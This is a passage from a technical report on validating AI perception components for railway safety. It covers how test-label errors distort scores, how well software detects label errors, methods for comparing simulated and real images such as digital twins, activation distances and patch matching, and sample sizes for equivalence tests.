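The errors the team introduces must also match those in the labels used to train the component in use. The number of those errors is unknown, so the team should have experts check a random sample of the labels and count each type of error, separately for clear weather and fog. The team can then alter labels at the measured error rates and at higher ones. If the loss stays within ε even at the higher rates, the team has some margin in case the experts overlooked errors.

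A team that can afford accurate labels for only part of its training data has little reason to assume that errors will matter less in the full set. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues removed half the boxes, the score fell by 4.9 points with training on 1% of BDD100K and by 4.8 points with training on 10%. The loss was smaller relative to the score, which had risen from 14.4 to 18.7, but a tolerance set in points would not reflect that. It is safer to run the test on a dataset close to the full size.

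### How errors in test labels change the score

Suppose the obstacle detector's 1,000 real images again contain 1,000 obstacles. The detector finds 920, misses 80 and raises 30 false alarms. The annotators overlooked 100 hard-to-see obstacles, of which the detector finds 60 and misses 40.

| | Complete labels | 100 labels missing |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled obstacles | 1,000 | 900 |
| Counted as found | 920 | 860 |
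| Counted as missed | 80 | 40 |
| Counted as false alarms | 30 | 90 |
| Miss rate | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Correct share of detections | 96.8% | 90.5% |

The 60 correct detections without labels count as false alarms, so the detector seems to raise three times as many false alarms as it does. In addition, 40 real misses are not counted. The uncounted misses are the more serious error for a safety case, because obstacles that are hard for people to see are often hard for the detector too.

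The same gaps can distort a comparison of real and simulated images. If the simulator labels every obstacle and the detector misses 8% of those in the real images, the real images will seem easier by 3.6 points only because their labels are incomplete. Simulated labels can also have gaps. The labels in *FogDrive* include at least 99% of vehicles within about 40 metres but only 87.8% overall, because distant vehicles reflect too few simulated laser pulses to trigger a label.

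To measure the effect of errors in test labels, a team can save the component's outputs and score them once against the original labels and once against a corrected set. The team doesn't retrain the component, so its outputs don't vary between runs, and any difference between the two scores comes from the labels.

Penquitt and colleagues did this on a large scale. Annotators marked every object they could see with a point, in three rounds, and then drew boxes around the marked objects. At least 11 people judged what each box contained. The new labels included 5% more objects than the originals in Cityscapes, 9% more in the Pascal VOC photographs, 40% more in COCO and 60% more in KITTI. These are the average precision scores of three detectors against the original and new labels:

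| Detector | Cityscapes | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 34.2 → 43.8 | 56.9 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 38.2 → 42.5 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 78.5 → 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 38.1 → 44.4 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 74.7 → 26.7 |

The researchers say the ranking of detectors remained largely stable, but on KITTI it did not. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a description in words, rose from fourth of six detectors to first. The detectors trained on KITTI's own labels lost around 50 points, probably because they had learned to ignore the objects that those labels leave out. *RePOPE* (2025) also found that corrected labels changed the ranking of models that answer whether an object is in a COCO image. The original "yes" answers contained many more errors than the "no" answers.

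Much of the change in KITTI's labels happened because its makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled, whereas Penquitt and colleagues labelled everything visible. Missing labels amount to 57% of the original number if every object counts, but only 2.4% if the count is limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators clearly agreed on. A team therefore has to decide which objects matter for safety before it can say how many labels are missing. For a train, a distant person 30 pixels tall may matter a great deal, but the 40-pixel limit would exclude them.

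The same group (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) had earlier studied pedestrians alone in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*. They re-annotated 1,497 KITTI images that originally had 896 pedestrian labels. They found 228 missing pedestrians and 156 with badly placed boxes, excluding the unlabelled regions and anyone under 25 pixels tall.

Justo Miro and colleagues instead made the test labels worse. They moved the boxes in a driving dataset at random, by distances typical of the errors they had measured, and one detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0. This 4.5-point drop is almost twice the detector's lead over an earlier detector. The drop may overstate the problem, because they had measured the errors in the ten recordings with the fastest traffic.

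### Finding errors automatically

Re-annotating everything is expensive, so software that flags suspicious labels is attractive. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest confident learning, which looks for labels that conflict with a separate model's confident predictions. In their case study, the team must either correct the labels of the flagged images or exclude those images.

Excluding flagged images can unbalance a dataset. If the software flags 5% of the 800 clear images and 30% of the 200 foggy ones, 760 clear and 140 foggy images remain. The share of foggy images falls from 20% to under 16%, and the obstacle detector's miss rate falls from 8% to 7.3%, although neither the detector nor any label has changed. Correcting the labels instead of excluding the images avoids this imbalance.

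Current methods also miss many errors. Penquitt and colleagues tested three specialised methods on the real errors they had found. A simpler method, which lists a detector's unmatched detections in order of confidence, beat all three on every dataset. It still found only 62% of the errors on KITTI, where 43% of its warnings were wrong, and 51% on COCO, where 62% were wrong. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains software on simulated errors, but the researchers found that success on simulated errors poorly predicts success on real ones. *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses vision-language models, flagged 39 genuine errors in KITTI, although that number doesn't show how many it missed.

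Software detects some errors in outlines more easily than others. *Contrastive Mask Fidelity* (2026) deliberately introduced errors into the outlines in aerial and satellite images. Its check caught 70–92% of shifted outlines and 52–86% of shrunken ones, but at most 61% of enlarged ones, and none in some datasets. A team that relied on such a check could easily miss that an annotator always draws outlines too wide.

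The most serious limitation is that a detector can't reveal a missing label for an object it didn't detect. In the 2025 study of pedestrians, two detectors proposed boxes for only 186 and 260 of the 330 clearest label errors, so no method of ranking their proposals could have found the rest. For the obstacle detector, suppose the team reviews all 90 apparent false alarms and adds the 60 missing labels. The number of false alarms is now correct, but the 40 obstacles that both the annotators and the detector missed still have no labels. The measured miss rate is now 40 of the 960 labelled obstacles, or 4.2%, which is further from the true 8% than before.

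This is a risk with the "data flywheel", which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard in the car industry. Developers flag apparent mistakes the model makes in use, send them for relabelling and retrain the model. This is a sensible way to improve training data, but correcting a test set in the same way favours the component whose apparent mistakes were flagged. When a team compares two components, relabelling turns that component's false alarms into correct detections but leaves the other's unchanged.

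Low-effort corrections can also do harm. Penquitt and colleagues found in 2025 that simply asking 11 people whether each box contained a pedestrian introduced several hundred new errors, and that low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed. Suggestions can also sway annotators. For kitchen objects, people who saw a suggestion in the 2026 study gave that answer 17 percentage points more often than people who did not, but the study found no such effect on KITTI.

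A team can estimate what its corrections have missed by drawing a random sample of images, flagged or not, and having people label them from scratch without seeing the detector's output. In a sample of 200 of the obstacle detector's 1,000 images, they should find about 8 of the 40 obstacles that still have no label. Multiplying by five gives 40, and adding the known misses gives 80 misses among 1,000 obstacles, the true rate of 8%. The sample's labels may also be incomplete, since even the new KITTI labels lacked about 12% of the visible objects when experts checked them.

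## Comparing simulated with real data

A simulated image and a photograph usually differ in more than their origin, whereas two sets of labels can be compared on the same image. Schnitzer and colleagues need to compare simulated and real data because developers can rarely photograph the situations in which a train's safety functions matter most, such as accidents. Developers instead use simulated scenes, altered photographs or images from generative AI. The robustness requirement in the case study also depends on this comparison, because it uses altered photographs to represent bad weather.

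The requirement limits the difference in performance between the two kinds of data:

|PI(D_real) − PI(D_synth)| ≤ ε

D_real and D_synth are the real and synthetic datasets, and PI is the performance indicator, as in the label sensitivity test. The left-hand side equals the simulation-to-real gap only if the datasets match. Otherwise it also includes the effect of differences in their content.

### What the requirement measures

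If the obstacle detector's developers set ε at 5 points and use the full datasets, the requirement gives the wrong result for both of the simulators described earlier. The harmless one fails with a gap of 6 points, and the one that makes obstacles too easy to see passes with a gap of zero. Matching the datasets on weather changes the first gap to zero and the second to 4 points.

The harmless simulator now passes, as it should. But the other one still passes too, although its gap in fog is 8 points. Differences in opposite directions can even cancel out in matched datasets, as they do for this third simulator:

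| | Share of each dataset | Real miss rate | Simulated miss rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 5% | 7% | +2 points |
| Fog | 20% | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| All | 100% | 8% | 8% | 0 |

The team should therefore apply the requirement to each important kind of scene as well as to the whole dataset.

The requirement also uses the absolute difference, so it treats both directions of error alike. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose real failures, from false alarms, when it produces failures that never happen in reality. False confidence is more serious because it can put a dangerous train into service, while false alarms waste engineers' time. A team could therefore set two limits, for example by allowing the simulated miss rate to be up to 5 points above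 the real one but only 2 points below it.

### Comparing neuron activations

Schnitzer and colleagues consider a comparison of performance insufficient by itself, because the result depends so heavily on the datasets. They add a second requirement, which concerns what happens inside the network. The team records how strongly the neurons in chosen layers respond to real and to synthetic images, then compares the two distributions of responses:

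Δ(P_real, P_synth) ≤ ε

Δ measures the distance between two distributions, and this ε is a separate threshold from the one for performance. The test could show that a network processes simulated images differently from real ones even though its scores on both are similar.

Activations, like performance, depend on content, so this test also needs matched datasets. Suppose one neuron in the obstacle detector is active on 10% of clear images and 90% of foggy ones, whether they are real or simulated. It is then active on 26% of the real dataset and 58% of the foggier simulated one. The test would show a large difference even though the neuron responds the same way to real and simulated fog.

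Unmatched content can also hide a difference. If the neuron is active on only 5% of the clear simulated images and 40% of the foggy ones, it is active on 26% of the simulated images overall, the same as for the real images. If the simulated dataset had the same mix of weather as the real one, the figure would be 12%, and the test would show that the neuron responds too weakly to simulated images.

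Differences in scene content probably distort comparisons of simulated and real data most in a network's later layers. In *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a standard image network on images from the KITTI dataset of real street scenes and from two simulated copies of those scenes. In the early layers, the responses clustered by dataset, which suggests that these layers respond to visual style. In the deeper layers, images of the same scene moved closer together even when they came from different datasets. If the datasets contain different scenes, a comparison of deep layers could therefore mainly measure that difference.

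An activation distance has no natural unit, so a team cannot easily tell how large a distance would be dangerous. As a baseline, the team can calculate the distance between two real datasets with the same mix of content, such as recordings from two different days, and then check how much larger the distance between real and simulated data is.

Yao and colleagues give an example of such reference values, although they measured style rather than the activations of a safety component. On their scale, three real driving datasets lay 0.10 to 0.14 from the centre of the real images, while the two simulated copies of KITTI lay roughly 0.3 away. A distance of 0.14 therefore does not indicate a simulator fault. Part of the separation between real and simulated data arises because the researchers trained their network to tell the two apart. nuScenes, the real dataset at 0.14, is the fairest check because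 they did not train on it.

### Replicas of recorded scenes

The most direct way to match content is to build a simulated copy of a real scene. Virtual KITTI contains copies of five KITTI video sequences, rebuilt in a game engine and also rendered in other weather.

Rößle, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DrivIng*, copied a whole route. They drove about 18 km of urban, suburban and highway roads by day, at dusk and at night, and annotators labelled the objects ten times per second, in some 63,000 frames. The replica, or digital twin, of the route in the CARLA simulator has more than 1,200 hand-made buildings and 10,000 traffic signs. To replay a recorded frame, the software does the following:

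1. It clears all vehicles and people from the simulated scene.
2. It puts the simulated camera car at the position that the satellite receiver recorded.
3. It puts each labelled object at its recorded position and angle, using a model of the same class and the most similar size.
4. It records the simulated sensor data and moves on to the next frame.

The software places every object anew in each frame, so position errors cannot build up. A second mode lets the simulated traffic react to the camera car, which is useful for testing driving decisions. But the scenes in this mode gradually stop matching the recording, so the exact replay is better for comparing detectors.

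Replaying the recorded traffic in the simulator keeps differences in traffic from confounding the comparison between real and simulated data. The real recordings contain an average of 20.6 objects per frame by day but 12.8 at night, so day and night scenes differ in more than light. Because each replay has the same traffic as its original, a team can compare real night with simulated night fairly, although comparing night with day would still require matching. The two versions still differ in their vehicles because the simulator has a limited choice of models. Replay also copies any gaps in the labels, so a distant person whom annotators overlooked appears in the photograph but not in the replica.

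Calling something a digital twin does not guarantee that it matches. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines replicas of two real intersections, one in Hannover and one in Los Angeles, watched by roadside lidar. Detectors trained only on the replicas did poorly on real data mainly because of four differences:

- the replicas contained no walking pedestrians;
- a simulated frame had about 220,000 laser points, while the real test frames had been cropped to 50,000;
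- simulated objects were smaller and had fewer points on them, and their boxes were tighter than those that human annotators drew;
- the Hannover replica was out of line with the real sensor's coordinates.

The missing pedestrians are a difference in content and the tighter boxes are a difference in labelling, so neither reflects how realistic the simulated laser is. Someone comparing only overall scores would have blamed the simulator for both. The researchers concluded that most of the achievable improvement would come from correcting the replicas, not the detector. A railway team that builds a replica should check its balance as it would for any other pair of datasets, including the number of points or pixels on each object.

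Other researchers build replicas directly from driving logs. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reconstructs a recorded drive in CARLA, then trains a rendering model on the recording's camera frames. The model's images were closer in appearance to the original frames than CARLA's standard renderings from the same viewpoints. A detector may still react differently to them than to the original frames.

*RealEngine* (2025) gave driving models real sensor data and then reconstructed data for the same scenes, and scored the routes that the models planned from each. The scores differed by about 1%. This is encouraging for route planning but is weaker evidence about detection, because a planner may choose the same route whether or not it has detected a person standing well away from the road.

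Replicas also limit a team to places that somebody has modelled. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) could pair only those South Korean recordings that lay inside the districts covered by its simulator's maps. The paper trained an image generator on these pairs and also applied it to simulated drives that nobody had recorded, so it had no photographs to compare those results with. Railways have an advantage here because a train runs on a fixed route, which a team could model from end to end.

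### Repeating drives on a test track or in a laboratory

On a closed track, a team can control the real scene as well as the simulated one. The TWICE dataset consists of test-track drives that its developers repeated in the laboratory with a digital twin. Rößle and colleagues point out that it covers only short, predefined scenarios, so, as with test halls, greater control comes with less variety.

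Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model car and its digital twin on indoor tracks with the same layouts and obstacles. They ran hundreds of tests in four versions that replaced simulated parts with real ones:

| Version | Car's movement | Images given to the driving software |
|---|---|---|
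| Fully simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated objects added |
| Fully real | Real | Real |

Since the layouts match, the difference between the first two versions is due to the car's movement, and the difference between the second and the last is due to the images. The images contributed more to differences in driving behaviour than the movement did. Of the three partly or fully simulated versions, mixed reality came closest to the real tests.

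A similar method could suit an obstacle detector. If the team adds a simulated obstacle to a photograph of the line, the weather, lighting and background match automatically. The team would still need some photographs with real obstacles to check that the detector doesn't respond to the join between the simulated obstacle and the photograph. The indoor tests had no fog or rain, so they can't show how the balance between images and movement would change in bad weather.

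### Results in different kinds of weather

Snow and fog give the most reason to use simulation, but the evidence about how well it represents them is weak. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, recorded roads in and around Beijing in one winter and trained detectors on the clear recordings. They then tested the detectors on real bad conditions, and on clear recordings to which software had added simulated ones. These are a camera-based detector's average precision scores for cars, with three of the software packages:

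| Condition | Real | 3D_Corruptions_AD | MultiCorrupt | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 31.5 |
| Blurred image | 15.0 | 23.3 | 29.6 | 28.6 |

Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its score is within 30% of the real score. All three packages meet this standard in light snow, but in fog their scores are about three to four times the real score. Taken at face value, these scores mean that simulated fog is far too easy for this detector, so testing on it would give false confidence.

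However, the real fog and the simulated fog are in different scenes. A fourth package scored 38.8 in every condition, presumably because it leaves camera images unchanged, so 38.8 is probably the detector's score on the clear scenes. If so, simulated fog lowered the score by 8 to 16 points. The detector's clear-weather score for the real foggy scenes is unknown. If cars in those scenes were farther away or more often hidden than in the simulated ones, some of the gap is due to that difference rather than to the fog.

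The lidar results suggest that scene content affected the scores. A lidar-based detector scored higher in real moderate snow (58.2) than in real light snow (54.1), and heavier snow is unlikely to make cars easier to find. In fog, this detector scored higher on real data (37.6) than on simulated data (24.4), the reverse of the camera result. The same package's simulated fog can therefore appear too easy for a camera and too hard for a lidar. Some scores are exactly the same across different packages, so small differences in these results mean little.

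A team could run a much better test with photographs of the same place in fog and in clear weather, such as the ACDC pairs. It would add simulated fog of similar density to the clear photograph, then compare the detector's results on the simulated and real fog. The team would still need to match moving objects between the photographs. Replicas could also provide results for each condition. Rößle and colleagues have the recordings to do this for day, dusk and night, but they tested detectors only on the real recordings.

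### Matching patches of unpaired images

Most teams have real and simulated images that show different scenes. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, developed a way to compare such datasets by matching small parts of the images. They used it on a detector that finds red and green cones for a small robot car:

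1. Choose a cone in the first dataset and take a patch of the image centred on it.
2. Find every patch in each dataset whose labels are similar to those in the chosen patch.
3. Compare the detector's IoU scores on the two groups of patches.
4. Repeat this for every cone in the first dataset, and average the results.

The labels are the boxes around the cones, and the similarity of two patches is the IoU of their boxes. The IoU here compares two sets of correct labels instead of a prediction with a label. In the main experiment, patches measured 120 by 120 pixels and counted as similar if their IoU was at least 0.8. A patch with a cone of the same size and the same neighbours would count as similar, but one with a distant cone or a large neighbour would not. Unlike nearest-neighbour matching, which compares single pairs, the method compares groups of similar objects.

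To compare two groups of scores, the researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the scores in one group must move to turn it into the other. For two groups of n scores, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is:

W₁ = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose the detector's IoU scores on four real obstacles are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and its scores on four similar simulated ones are all 0.7. Both averages are 0.7, so there is no gap under the usual requirement. The Wasserstein distance is 0.2, because every real score has to move by that much to match the simulated ones. It therefore reflects the fact that the detector outlines half of the real obstacles badly but none of the simulated ones.

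The distance can't be negative, so chance differences push it above zero even when simulation has no effect. Elmquist and colleagues therefore compare real data with other real data to show how large a distance to expect without simulation. The distance also doesn't show whether the scores differ in their average or in their spread, so they also calculate the absolute difference between the averages. Neither measure shows which dataset is easier, so a team should also report the signed difference between the averages.

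#### The cone experiment

The researchers drove the robot car along an S-shaped path between cones in a laboratory, while a motion-capture system recorded its position. They then built a simple virtual copy of the room and moved a simulated camera along the same path. They trained one detector only on real images and another only on simulated ones. Both had an average IoU of about 0.8 on their test sets, so a Wasserstein distance of 0.08 would be about a tenth of that average.

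The detector trained on real images performed almost identically on real and simulated cones, but the one trained on simulated images showed a large gap between the two. The simulator and the test images were the same in both cases, so the simulation-to-real gap depends on the detector's training data as well as the simulator. A team that retrains its component has to measure the gap again.

For the baseline, the researchers split the real images into three sets of 100, with about 1,400 cones in each, and did the same with the simulated images. For the detector trained on simulated images, the distances between two simulated sets were small compared with those between simulated and real sets, so chance could not explain the larger distances. For the detector trained on real images, all the distances were small, including those between real and simulated sets.

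The researchers also measured overlap, the share of cones in one dataset that have at least one similar cone in the other. It was about 60% when both sets were real or both simulated, and about 50% when one was real and the other simulated. The simulated images, which used a replica of the same room, therefore covered roughly five-sixths of what a second set of real images would have. The researchers suggest that differences in labelling, cone models or the lens model may account for the remaining gap.

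A low overlap still limits the conclusion, because the comparison leaves out the cones without a match. In a second experiment, in a hallway, the unmatched examples tended to be the more complex ones. If the same happened on a railway, the matched scenes would be easier than average, and the scenes that the team could not compare might be the dangerous ones. The overlap can also differ depending on which dataset it is measured from. If most simulated scenes have a real match but few real scenes have a simulated one, the simulator is repeating a narrow range of situations. For a safety case, the share of real scenes with a simulated match matters more than the share of simulated scenes with a real match.

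The hallway experiment also shows that a baseline from one location may be too narrow. The detector trained on simulated images performed similarly in the simulated laboratory and hallway, but its performance on similar cones differed considerably between the real laboratory and hallway. A team whose real data all come from one station can't tell whether a gap is due to simulation or would also appear at the next station.

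#### Small shifts of the camera

Even a careful replica has small position errors, which can distort comparisons of individual pairs. Elmquist and colleagues simulated the laboratory drive repeatedly, randomly varying only the camera's position (with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each direction) and angle (1 degree around each axis). The images looked almost the same, but the detector's scores on individual cones changed noticeably. The average difference between paired scores was larger than the Wasserstein distance between groups of similar cones.

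Part of this advantage follows from how the Wasserstein distance is calculated. It matches two sets of scores so that the total difference is as small as possible, so on the same scores it cannot exceed the average absolute difference between pairs. Paired data can still be useful. If the team subtracts the real score from the simulated one in each pair and keeps the sign, random differences largely cancel out in the average. The problem arises when the team ignores the signs or treats a change in a single pair as proof of a simulator fault.

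#### Limits and extensions of the method

The measured gap changed only slightly when the researchers varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 and the patch size from 80 to 180 pixels across. Stricter thresholds and larger patches did reduce the overlap, because fewer patches counted as similar.

A more serious limit for railway use is that the boxes describe only the size and arrangement of the objects. If two patches have identical boxes, one could show a person in fog and the other a person in sunshine. That didn't matter in a laboratory with constant lighting, but it does on a railway, so a railway team should first sort its images by weather, time of day and type of obstacle, and match patches only within each group. The team should also give missed obstacles an IoU of 0.

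In *Evaluating a GAN for enhancing camera simulation for robotics* (2022), the same three researchers extended the method to networks that label every pixel, as the track detector does. Such images have no single object to centre a patch on, so the researchers chose patches at random and defined similarity as the share of pixels with the same label, with a threshold of 0.75. They compared the Cityscapes street photographs with video game images, and with versions of those images that a generative network had made more realistic.

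The enhancement reduced the gap by 20–30% for a network that the researchers had trained themselves on Cityscapes. For a ready-made network trained on more varied data, the original game images were closer to reality than the enhanced ones. The researchers suspect that the varied training had made this network less sensitive to visual style. Images that look more realistic to people may therefore not be a better substitute for real data, and the team has to check whether they are for its own component.

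### Whether the component uses the same evidence

A component can give the same answer on a real and a simulated image for different reasons. A track detector might find the track by its rails in a photograph, but by an unnaturally sharp edge of the gravel in a simulated image. Its scores on the two would match, but the simulated test would not measure how well it detects track when the rails are dirty or partly hidden.

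Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measured how often a model whose outputs agree on a real and a simulated image also relies on similar evidence in both. They took 96 pairs of matching images from KITTI and its simulated copy, and used ten image generators to produce further synthetic versions of each scene. They tested three fixed models: one that predicts a steering angle, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines.

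To find the evidence behind an output, a program gradually alters the image until the output changes by a set amount, while keeping the alteration as small as possible. The altered areas form a map of the evidence the model relied on. The researchers made these maps for the real and synthetic images in each pair, reduced each map to a 16 by 16 grid, and calculated the mean squared difference between the two.

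If agreement in outputs were a good guide to agreement in evidence, pairs with similar outputs would have a small distance between their maps, and the correlation between the two measures would be close to −1. It was nowhere near that:

| Model | Correlation | 95% interval | Correlation on two other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
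| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | −0.02 |

For steering, pairs with more similar outputs had slightly less similar evidence. The distance between the models' internal activations on real and synthetic images also correlated only weakly with how similar the evidence was, at most 0.20 in either direction. This matters for the activation test that Schnitzer and colleagues propose, because a model could pass both of their requirements and still rely on different parts of the real and synthetic images.

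A weak correlation could also mean that the evidence maps are meaningless, so Safaei and colleagues tested the maps on a case with a known answer. They added a small patch to the corner of the images and retrained two copies of the steering model. One copy learned to read the steering angle from the brightness of the patch, while the other had to keep using the road. On 60 test images, both copies agreed equally well with the original model, so the difference was visible only in their maps. The first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, and it was about twice as far from the original model's map as the second copy's map was.

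This shows that the method can detect when the steering model relies on a wrong reason. The researchers couldn't construct a similar test for the other two models. They repeated the measurements with a different way of finding the evidence, and the results agreed well for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but barely for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The overall finding held either way, but the distance for a particular generator or image is unreliable for the steering and lane-line models.

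The quality of the generated images is another limitation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement between outputs on real and generated images was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. Most of these images would fail any strict performance test, so the study provides little evidence about simulators good enough to pass one. Three of the generators produced visibly bad images, but the correlations stayed weak when the researchers excluded them. All 96 pairs came from only three scenes, and the researchers did not compare different kinds of weather.

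Safaei and colleagues recommend the method for finding suspicious cases rather than certifying a simulator. A team would first compare outputs, then have people inspect the pairs in which the outputs agree but the evidence differs. Once the pairs existed, the whole comparison took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. The method requires paired images because maps from different scenes would differ even if the model used the same kind of evidence in both.

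### The state of the field and the safe.trAIn result

Researchers have worked more on narrowing the simulation-to-real gap than on finding out when it changes a test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of automated driving, selected from 4,195 publications, and found that 76% propose ways to reduce the gap. Although 94% report some form of measurement or validation, only 61 studies, about a quarter, use more than one family of measures, such as sensor data, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. Most therefore can't show whether better images lead to more reliable conclusions about safety. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that including real data in a simulator doesn't by itself show that simulated and real tests would agree.

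Schnitzer and colleagues developed their requirements for the safe.trAIn project. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), two of the project's researchers report that it could not demonstrate that it had resolved the concern about synthetic data. They knew of no publication that had done so sufficiently for any system. There were ways to measure the gap between synthetic and real data, and a theoretical argument for dealing with it, but no convincing evidence.

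Zeller and Schnitzer say that existing methods can deal with inaccurate labels, lack of robustness and most of the other concerns on their list. The project had not demonstrated this for synthetic data, rare situations, uncertainty or changes in the data after the train enters service. It did not address uncertainty at all, and it had not applied the available methods for detecting changes in the data.

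Given this outcome, a team can't cite safe.trAIn as proof that simulated images can replace real ones in a railway safety case. It has to produce that evidence for its own component, and any robustness result that relies on artificially altered photographs needs the same support. The project's simulated images weren't necessarily poor, since Zeller and Schnitzer report neither a measured gap nor a failed threshold, and they don't say whether unmatched content contributed to the difficulty. A narrower demonstration may still be possible, such as one for a single detector on one line in clear weather.

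## How many data points are needed

The number of images a comparison needs depends on what it is meant to show. A few hundred per dataset may be enough to show that a simulator makes obstacles much easier to see. Showing that the simulator makes almost no difference takes thousands, and showing that a detector almost never fails can take more than anyone could collect.

The claim therefore has to be specific. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate people in experiments, recommends naming the quantity to compare. For the obstacle detector, that quantity could be the miss rate in fog. The intended use then determines the tolerance, which is in the same units as the quantity.

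### Finding a difference and ruling one out

A significance test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be to occur by chance if the two true miss rates were equal. If this probability is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%, testers call the difference statistically significant. The power of the test is its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target.

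Suppose a team tests a simulator that makes obstacles too easy to detect, using 100 real and 100 simulated images with the same mix of weather. The detector misses 8 real obstacles and 4 simulated ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates runs from about −3 to 11 percentage points, which includes zero, so the difference is not significant even though simulation halves the miss rate. With so few images, the test had only about a 22% chance of finding the difference. If a non-significant result counted as proof that the miss rates were equal, a team could make passing easier by testing fewer images.

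*Validation of automatic passenger counting* (Siebert and Ellenberger, 2018) describes a mistake in how public transport companies tested devices that count passengers at vehicle doors. A German industry recommendation allowed a systematic error of at most 1%, but the test it specified was for any difference from zero. At the planned sample sizes, the test had a power of only 50%, so a device that was wrong by 1% had an even chance of passing. Good devices also began to fail. In one constructed example, a device made errors of one, two and two passengers in three measurements covering at least 1,000 passengers. It failed because its errors, though tiny, were very consistent. A different test replaced this one in the recommendation in July 2018.

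The performance requirements that Schnitzer and colleagues propose have a similar weakness if a team only checks whether the measured difference is within ε. A simulator whose true gap is exactly ε would pass about half the time. They call for enough data to give statistically significant results, but this doesn't rule out the problem because they don't name the test.

The appropriate test is an equivalence test, which assumes that the true gap is at least ε in either direction and checks whether the data contradict this. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap of +ε or more and one to rule out a gap of −ε or less, and both must succeed. To run the test, the team calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks that all of it lies between −ε and +ε. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at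 its own end. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, recommend this kind of test for checking whether medical AI works equally well for different groups of patients.

A difference can be significant and still be within the tolerance, or be neither, as these invented results show for a tolerance of 2 points:

| Images per dataset | Real miss rate | Simulated miss rate | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Significant difference? | Shown to be within 2 points? |
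|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 4.0% | −1.5 to 9.5 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 3.2 to 4.8 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 8.0% | 7.9% | −0.8 to 1.0 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 8.3% | 8.0% | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

With 100,000 images in each dataset, even a gap of 0.3 points is significant, although it hardly matters for safety.

### Sample sizes for two separate datasets

To find a difference between two true miss rates p₁ and p₂, each dataset needs this many independent images:

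n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here α is the accepted chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and β is the accepted chance of overlooking one that does. The z values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 for 80% power. For miss rates of 8% and 4%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0736 + 0.0384) / 0.04² ≈ 550

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses a slightly more elaborate formula, which gives 553.

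For an equivalence test, the tolerance replaces the difference in the denominator. If both true miss rates are p, each dataset needs:

n = (z_α + z_{β/2})² × 2p(1 − p) / ε²

In this formula, α is the accepted chance of passing a simulator whose true gap is ε, and β is the accepted chance of failing one with no gap. The test can fail at either end of the interval, so each end gets half of β. For miss rates of 8% and a tolerance of 2 points, with one-sided 5% tests and 80% power:

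n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.1472 / 0.02² ≈ 3,150

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number. A small true gap also makes equivalence much harder to show, because it leaves less room before the limit. Some related claims need these numbers of images:

| Claim about the obstacle detector | True miss rates | Images per dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rates differ | 8% and 4% | 550 |
| The simulated rate is less than 2 points below the real one | 8% and 8% | 2,280 |
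| The gap is within 2 points | 8% and 8% | 3,150 |
| The gap is within 2 points | 8% and 7% | 8,600 |
| The gap is within 1 point | 8% and 8% | 12,600 |

The one-sided claim needs fewer data points because it only guards against false confidence. A team that can tolerate false alarms from its simulator may not need a stronger claim.

With 1,000 images in each dataset and a miss rate of 8%, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates extends about 2.0 percentage points either side of zero, even if the detector misses exactly 80 obstacles in both. A test with a tolerance of 2 points would therefore fail almost regardless of the result. Siebert and Ellenberger found a similar minimum sample size effect for passenger counters. If the errors have a standard deviation of 15%, a device needs at least 865 measurements to have any chance of meeting a 1% tolerance.

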